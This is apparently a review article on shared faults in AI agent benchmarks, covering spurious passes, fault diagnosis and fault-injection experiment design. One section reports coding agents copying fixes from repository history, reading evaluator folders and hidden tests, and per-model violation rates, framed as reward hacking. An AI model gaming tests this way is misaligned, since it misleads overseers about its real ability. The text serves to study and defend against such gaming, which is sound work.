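| 1% | 46% | 83% |
| 10% | 80% | 33% |
| 50% | 99.97% | 9% |

The risk is greatest on hard tasks, where people have the most reason to run extra attempts. On a task the agent can't solve, going from one attempt to ten raises the chance of a false success from 5% to 40%.

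A rate of 5% is realistic as an average. It is close to the share of tasks that three models solved after opening the exact fix, and Le and colleagues found that mistakes in file permissions affected about 5% of cases in a full run. But attempts at the same task are not fully independent. If 5% of containers exposed the fix to every attempt and the rest never did, ten attempts would produce a spurious success on only 5% of tasks. Le and colleagues report that the faults they studied did not consistently affect the same cases across repeated runs, so the true figure probably lies between 5% and the 40% expected if attempts were independent.

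A fault that lets every attempt pass is harder to notice than one that lets through a single attempt in ten, since a lone pass may prompt someone to look more closely. If the tests load an old package that passes them, all ten attempts pass whatever the agents wrote. Someone reading the results could take this as a sign that the task was easy and the solutions are correct.

Such tasks also put a floor under a benchmark score. If every attempt passes on a share s of the tasks, then

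recorded average pass@k ≥ s

for any number of attempts, just as tasks that no attempt can pass impose a ceiling. If s is 5%, an agent that can't solve anything still scores 5%, and running it again doesn't reveal the problem.

### Is reading the history cheating?

Le and colleagues describe an agent working from a bug report that called the problem a regression, meaning that an old bug had returned. The agent searched the history for the original fix, found a change that also solved the current bug, and followed it almost line by line. Le and colleagues blame the benchmark for leaving the solution in the history, and do not consider the agent's behavior malicious because a developer would have done the same.

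Luo and colleagues take a stricter view and count the unauthorised use of a reference solution as a violation. They require evidence that the agent knowingly used a particular shortcut and that the shortcut affected the grade. Jain calls the behaviour reward hacking, but accepts that access to the history can be legitimate when a test measures how well agents use a real project's context.

Both sides have a point. Developers normally search a project's history, but the container is unrealistic because it includes records from after the bug was new, when a developer working on it could not have read a fix that did not exist yet.

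If the agent is cheating, the natural remedy is to forbid the behaviour, reject runs with it and train models to avoid it. Song and colleagues did some of this by blocking two commands and returning a warning. But banning particular commands is a weak safeguard, because an agent can often get the same information another way.

If the container is at fault, the remedy is to remove the information, which raises the question of how much history to leave. Gupta and colleagues kept everything up to the date of the bug, which is what a developer would have had. Le and colleagues, like Cursor, reduced the history to a single version. This removes useful background, but it also removes older changes that contain the answer to a regression.

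A copied fix counts as a success whatever the agent's motive, so the container needs repair either way to make the score accurate. Motive matters more for predicting how the agent will behave elsewhere.

Models differ widely in how often they take such shortcuts. Luo and colleagues counted violations on SWE-Bench-Pro tasks that the models had passed.

| Model | Attempts per task | Passed tasks with a violation |
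|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 1 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 0% |

The three attempts raised Opus 4.7's figure of 24%, because one violation in any passing attempt was enough to count. If all three attempts passed and were independent, 24% corresponds to about 9% per attempt.

The two newest models have low rates mostly because they used fixes from the history less often. Luo and colleagues don't attribute this to better alignment, because access to the history and the internet may have differed between the tests. Fable 5.1 passed 24 of the 36 tasks on which Fable 5 had committed a violation, which is further evidence that models copied many solutions to tasks they could have solved honestly.

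### Repairing the sandbox and checking the repair

Even after the history is cleaned, an agent may still find the solution if it is also stored elsewhere. In an early version of their system, Le and colleagues gave the agent administrator rights so that it could install software without errors. Those rights also let it read a folder meant for the evaluator, and in one run its edits matched the developers' fix exactly. The researchers now give the agent only the files it needs, keep the full folder in the evaluator's container and run the agent without administrator rights.

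Luo and colleagues found a similar problem after sealing the history of one task. The recorded shortcut no longer worked, but the container still had a readable copy of a hidden test, and one of seven new attempts found it. After they removed the copy, new attempts by two models produced one legitimate success and no further leak.

However, a few clean attempts are limited evidence that a repair worked. If each attempt had a one-in-seven chance of finding a remaining copy, eight attempts would all miss it 29% of the time. The repair must also reach the containers people use. SWE-bench's maintainers removed later history from their images, but Cursor had already downloaded its copies.

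A fresh sandbox for each attempt prevents one run from leaving answers for the next, but it can't remove a solution that is already in the sandbox image. The SWE-bench benchmarks also apply the agent's code changes in a separate container for scoring, whereas Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores the work in the agent's own sandbox. Separate scoring discards anything else the agent changed in its sandbox, but a copied fix still passes.

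Reviewing the log of a run can catch copying. In the system used by Luo and colleagues, a program first looks for warning signs, then one language model judges the run and a second challenges the verdict. If they disagree, a third model decides. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs by hand. They agreed on 31, and the automated verdict matched theirs on all of those. The other eight were probably the hardest cases, and the comparison doesn't measure the system's accuracy on them.

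An operator running parallel attempts can review each pass before accepting it, and reject it and move on to the next if it looks spurious. If the review caught 90% of spurious passes, the 40% risk in the earlier example would fall to about 5%.

A log that shows only passing tests won't reveal that they ran against an old copy of the package. A simple check is to break the edited program on purpose and rerun the tests. If they still pass, they are running another copy.

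## How to tell a shared fault from a hard task

If all five attempts at a task fail, the task may be too hard for the agent, or a shared fault may have stopped all five. The scores look the same in both cases. A hard task needs a better model or more attempts, whereas a fault needs to be repaired and, in training, the runs it spoiled need to be set aside.

### How much the scores alone can settle

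Bayes' rule gives the probability of a fault from how common such faults are, how often attempts normally succeed and how many have failed. Let q be the prior probability of a total fault, meaning one that makes success impossible, and p the success rate without it. After n failures and no successes,

P(fault | n failures) = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^n)

Suppose the probability of a fault is 5% before any attempts. An agent that normally succeeds 80% of the time would fail five times in a row by bad luck only 0.032% of the time, so five failures raise the probability of a fault to 99%. If the agent normally succeeds only 10% of the time, it would fail five times in a row by bad luck 59% of the time, so five failures raise the probability only to 8%. On a task that hard, a fault becomes more likely than not only after 28 failures in a row.

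Unanimous success needs the same scrutiny, because a shared fault can let every attempt pass, as when the tests run an old copy of the program. If the chance of such a fault is 5%, the calculation is the same, with p^n in place of (1 − p)^n.

| Normal success rate | Probability of a fault after five failures | Probability of a fault after five passes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | 14% |
| 50% | 63% | 63% |
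| 10% | 8% | 99.98% |

When every agent fails an easy task or every agent succeeds at a hard one, it may be a sign of a shared fault. A team that investigates only failures would miss the suspicious successes.

These figures assume that p is known for the task at hand, but people usually know only an average over many tasks. In an extreme case, an average of 80% could mean that the agent always solves four tasks in five and never solves the fifth. Five failures on the same task would then occur 20% of the time without any fault. The probability of a fault would be 21%, the same as after one failure, so repeating the task would add no information.

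Failures on different tasks are more informative. If the agent fails one attempt at each of five unrelated tasks, the probability of a fault that affects them all is 99% even in the extreme case. Comparing tasks doesn't help with a fault that affects only one of them, such as a missing package that no other task needs.

### Checks with a known outcome

Many benchmark tasks come with a reference solution that is known to be correct. Running it in the agent's sandbox tests the environment without depending on the agent's ability. Suppose the reference solution fails 90% of the time when there is a fault and 2% of the time when there isn't. On the hard task above, one failed reference run raises the probability of a fault from 8% to 80%, and one successful run lowers it to 0.9%. Without a reference run, it would take 42 failed attempts by agents to reach 80%.

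In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026) first ran all 100 of their tasks without faults, so that they would not mistake a badly defined task for a failure to recover.

A successful reference run tests only what the solution uses, though. A finished code change doesn't search the web, install packages or compete with nine other attempts for memory, so a fault in any of these could stop every agent while the reference solution still passes. A failed run doesn't identify the faulty part, and it may have failed only because the solution is out of date.

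The opposite check is to submit no solution at all. If an untouched project passes the tests, the passes of real attempts mean nothing.

A tool can be tested with a call whose answer someone already knows. If a librarian has counted 12 Icelandic records from before 1950 by hand, and the catalogue service returns 4,812 for the same search, the language filter isn't working. The call has to use the suspect feature, since a query by date alone would return a correct count. It also has to go through the same harness, credentials and cache as the agents' calls. Even then, a correct answer shows only that the tool handled that query correctly at that moment.

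Checks can be broken too. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system in which 67 checks ran empty code and passed for months. The mistake was found when someone deliberately broke a rule to test a new check and nothing happened. In the same system, a function looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without it for five days. Its tests passed because their author had arranged the test files based on the same wrong assumption.

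A known answer should also be something other than zero or an empty list. A backup in Wu's system failed for 60 days, partly because the operating system was also blocking the diagnostic tools. The tools returned nothing, and Wu's system recorded this as normal.

### Repeating and crossing attempts

Another test is to repeat the task in a separately built environment. If five attempts failed in the old environment, one success in the new one is only weak evidence of a shared fault. Even if the environments were equivalent, a single success among six attempts would fall in the new environment one time in six. Three successes in three attempts there would be much stronger evidence, since chance would produce that split only one time in 56.

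If an attempt produced a code change that failed the tests, applying the identical change in the second environment removes the agent's randomness from the comparison. A pass there points to a difference between the environments. This doesn't work if the fault misled the agent while it was writing the change, because the change itself is then wrong.

Failure in both environments leaves the question open, since both may have the same fault.

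Crossing two agents with two environments separates more explanations. The table assumes enough repetitions to rule out luck.

| Agent A, old environment | Agent B, old environment | Agent A, new environment | Agent B, new environment | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fault in the old environment |
| Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes | Agent A's ability, or a fault in its model server or harness |
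| Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Agent A's method needs something the old environment lacks |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Hard task, broken test, or a fault in both environments |

The third pattern is easy to misread if nobody tries the new environment. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) compared five designs for organising agents that work out value-added tax on invoices. In an early run, one two-agent design failed every case that required an amount. The harness had not given the last step the invoice amounts, and other designs got them only when an earlier agent happened to repeat them. The failures looked like a flaw in the two-agent design, but once the harness was fixed, that design tied for the highest accuracy, at 83%.

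The benchmark that He and Yu plan has a crossed design, with the same four combinations of models and evidence as their simulation. Each combination runs five times per task. A third of the proposals are safe, so a group that rejects everything can't do well.

### What error logs can add

Logs are the easiest evidence to check. If five attempts stop at the same step with the same message, they probably have a common cause, especially if attempts at unrelated tasks stopped at the same time.

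In the VAT study, another harness defect made every run of a timeout test fail. The harness was supposed to deliver the task and then lose the agent's reply, but it never delivered the task, so every retry began from an empty conversation. Anyone reading the transcript of a single run would see this. After the defect was repaired, 96.5% to 100% of the runs in each arrangement produced a result that passed the system's checks.

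Matching error messages don't prove a fault in the execution layer, because agents with the same model may all make the same invalid request. A message may also lose the original cause as programs pass it on. Wu describes an evening digest that failed for two days with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". Earlier jobs had used up a provider's free quota, but three programs had relayed the error in turn, each passing on less of the original.

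Silent faults leave no error to compare, so a reader has to find where the agent first relied on a wrong value. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *SSCBench* that automated analysis could tell whether an agent had adopted a false value but could not reliably locate where it first did so.

### Silent failures that people caught

All these tests start from a suspicion, but a silent fault may not raise one. Wu's system ran about 40 scheduled jobs, such as nightly summaries of notes, and had 4,286 unit tests (automatic tests of individual parts of a program) and 827 checks of its rules and settings. Over eight weeks in 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while the automatic indicators showed no problem. These failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days.

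A person reading the system's output caught roughly 70% of these silent failures, often because a digest looked shallow or hadn't arrived. In one incident, a malformed character made a request fail, and a logging mistake put the error messages into a cache of summaries. The language model that read the cache wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.) Ten agents reading that cache would all have started from the same error messages.

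Another incident was a shared fault in the strict sense. An automated tool added a new check to eight scripts but left out an import that the check needed. The check crashed in all eight, each script skipped it as designed, and every test still passed.

Wu also asked whether the system's own checks could have caught the first 15 incidents. The checks in place beforehand would not have fully caught any of them, but checks added afterwards would block 13 from recurring. Automatic checks therefore seem good at preventing known faults from recurring but poor at finding new kinds. A language model that reviewed the previous day's output found real problems, but it had a bug of its own and reported a complete message as cut off.

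The 70% figure comes from one system on one computer with one human operator, who may be unusually attentive. Unit tests caught almost none of the incidents partly because the collection excluded failures that a test caught at once. It also omits failures that nobody has noticed. The operator and an AI assistant, Claude, classified the incidents without independent reviewers, and Claude also drafted the paper. Even if the classification is right, 15 or 16 incidents out of 22 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 85%. The jobs were also not parallel attempts at one task, so the study shows that silent faults can escape a large test suite but doesn't measure how often they spoil a whole batch.

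### What fault-injection experiments leave out

Deliberately injecting faults could supply that missing rate, but most designs avoid shared faults. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with a mix of 30% timeouts, 25% server errors, 20% rate limits and 15% network errors, so 90% of the faults were obvious errors. The rest were partial, malformed or empty responses, and none was a complete answer with a wrong value.

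According to the published pseudocode, most of the faults also never reach the agent. The program selects 20% of calls for a fault, but then makes up to three recovery attempts itself, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. A fault reaches the agent only if all three fail, which happens in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. This may be part of the reason most models scored close to the maximum for robustness to faults.

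Each call gets a separate random draw for faults, so two runs of the same task rarely hit the same fault. The result is average accuracy with faults divided by average accuracy without them, so it can't show whether failures cluster in a few batches. Rabanser and colleagues list correlated failures among agents as an open problem.

Suresh Babu and Agrawal deliberately kept tasks from sharing a fault pattern. This makes sense for comparing recovery methods, because one unlucky pattern can't dominate the result, but it excludes the case where a service is down for everyone. The random draw for faults also changes with each recovery attempt, so a retry can escape the fault. That may help explain why simple retries reached 94.5% success, compared with 98.8% for their system.

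*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) reports the probability that two runs of a task both succeed. On travel tasks without injected faults, single runs succeeded 87.5% of the time and both runs succeeded 75.0% of the time, close to the 76.6% expected if runs were independent. The paper gives no matching pair of figures for runs with faults, so their correlation can't be calculated. Gupta also drew faults separately for each call, and defined a heavier setting with cascading failures but never ran it.

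At the same average success rate, sharing a fault lowers the chance that at least one of two runs succeeds but raises the chance that both do. A benchmark that reported only how often both runs succeed would make shared faults look beneficial.

Other studies keep faults separate in different ways. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) corrupted one of the model's weights throughout each faulty run, but picked a new corruption each time. On a real server, one corrupted copy of a model could serve many attempts. Kraishan let each fault occur once per run. ToolMaze gave every model the same faulty response but reported average success.

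The VAT study comes closer to giving every run the same fault. In one test, a tax-rate table returned an error on the first lookup for the same eight cases in every arrangement and every repeat. The error cleared on a retry, and at least 39 of the 40 affected runs in each arrangement recovered. In another test, all five repeats of a case received the same wrong intermediate record, and accuracy fell by 19.5 to 48.5 percentage points. The study reports only averages for both tests, but it releases the records of individual runs, so anyone could count how often all five repeats failed together.

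Among these works, only He and Yu's simulation measures how often agents fail together under a shared fault. With a faulty tool, two reviewers both erred 82.4% of the time. That equals the product of their separate error rates because the simulation makes reviewers err independently once the fault has occurred, which real agents might not do.

### An experiment that would measure the effect

A direct test would keep the average fault rate fixed and change only how the faults are distributed. Groups of five agents would answer counting questions with a tool that, when faulty, returns a wrong number on every call. In the first condition, the experimenters would decide separately for each agent whether its tool is faulty. In the second, they would decide once for the whole group. In the third, they would also decide once for the whole group, but each agent's faulty tool would return a different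 wrong number. This would separate the effect of failing together from the effect of agreeing on the same error.

Faults that are drawn separately should be drawn once per agent, not once per call. Otherwise the separate faults would be brief and the shared ones lasting, and the comparison would mix the effect of sharing with the effect of persistence.

Suppose the tool is faulty 20% of the time. An agent with a healthy tool is right 80% of the time, and its mistakes never match another agent's. With a faulty tool, it is right 30% of the time and otherwise repeats the tool's number. Single agents are then right 70% of the time in every condition. If a vote accepts an answer that at least three agents give, the expected results are:

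| Condition | At least one of five right | Vote right | Vote accepts a wrong answer | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate draw for each agent | 99.8% | 83.7% | 2.2% | 14.1% |
| One draw per group, same wrong number | 96.6% | 78.6% | 16.7% | 4.6% |
| One draw per group, different wrong numbers | 96.6% | 78.6% | 0% | 21.4% |

Sharing the fault lowers the accuracy of the vote by only five points, but it makes a confidently wrong result more than seven times as common. An experiment that recorded only accuracy would miss most of the effect and need far more data. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between the first two conditions would require about 60 groups per condition if the experiment measured wrong majorities, about 280 if it measured pass@5, and about 930 if it measured vote accuracy.

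Real agents also make matching mistakes when nothing is broken, so the experiment needs a condition without faults. It should include different kinds of model too, because the assumption that agents decide independently when a fault is present most needs testing.

It should also record what each agent saw before it used the wrong number, because otherwise five agents that ignored a warning would look the same as five that never received one. He et al. made an airline tool report that it had changed a reservation when it hadn't. Some agents looked up the reservation before telling the customer the change had gone through, and others only afterwards. Across all the paper's tests, 44 runs included both an agent adopting a false value and evidence against that value. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the value in only 17 of them.
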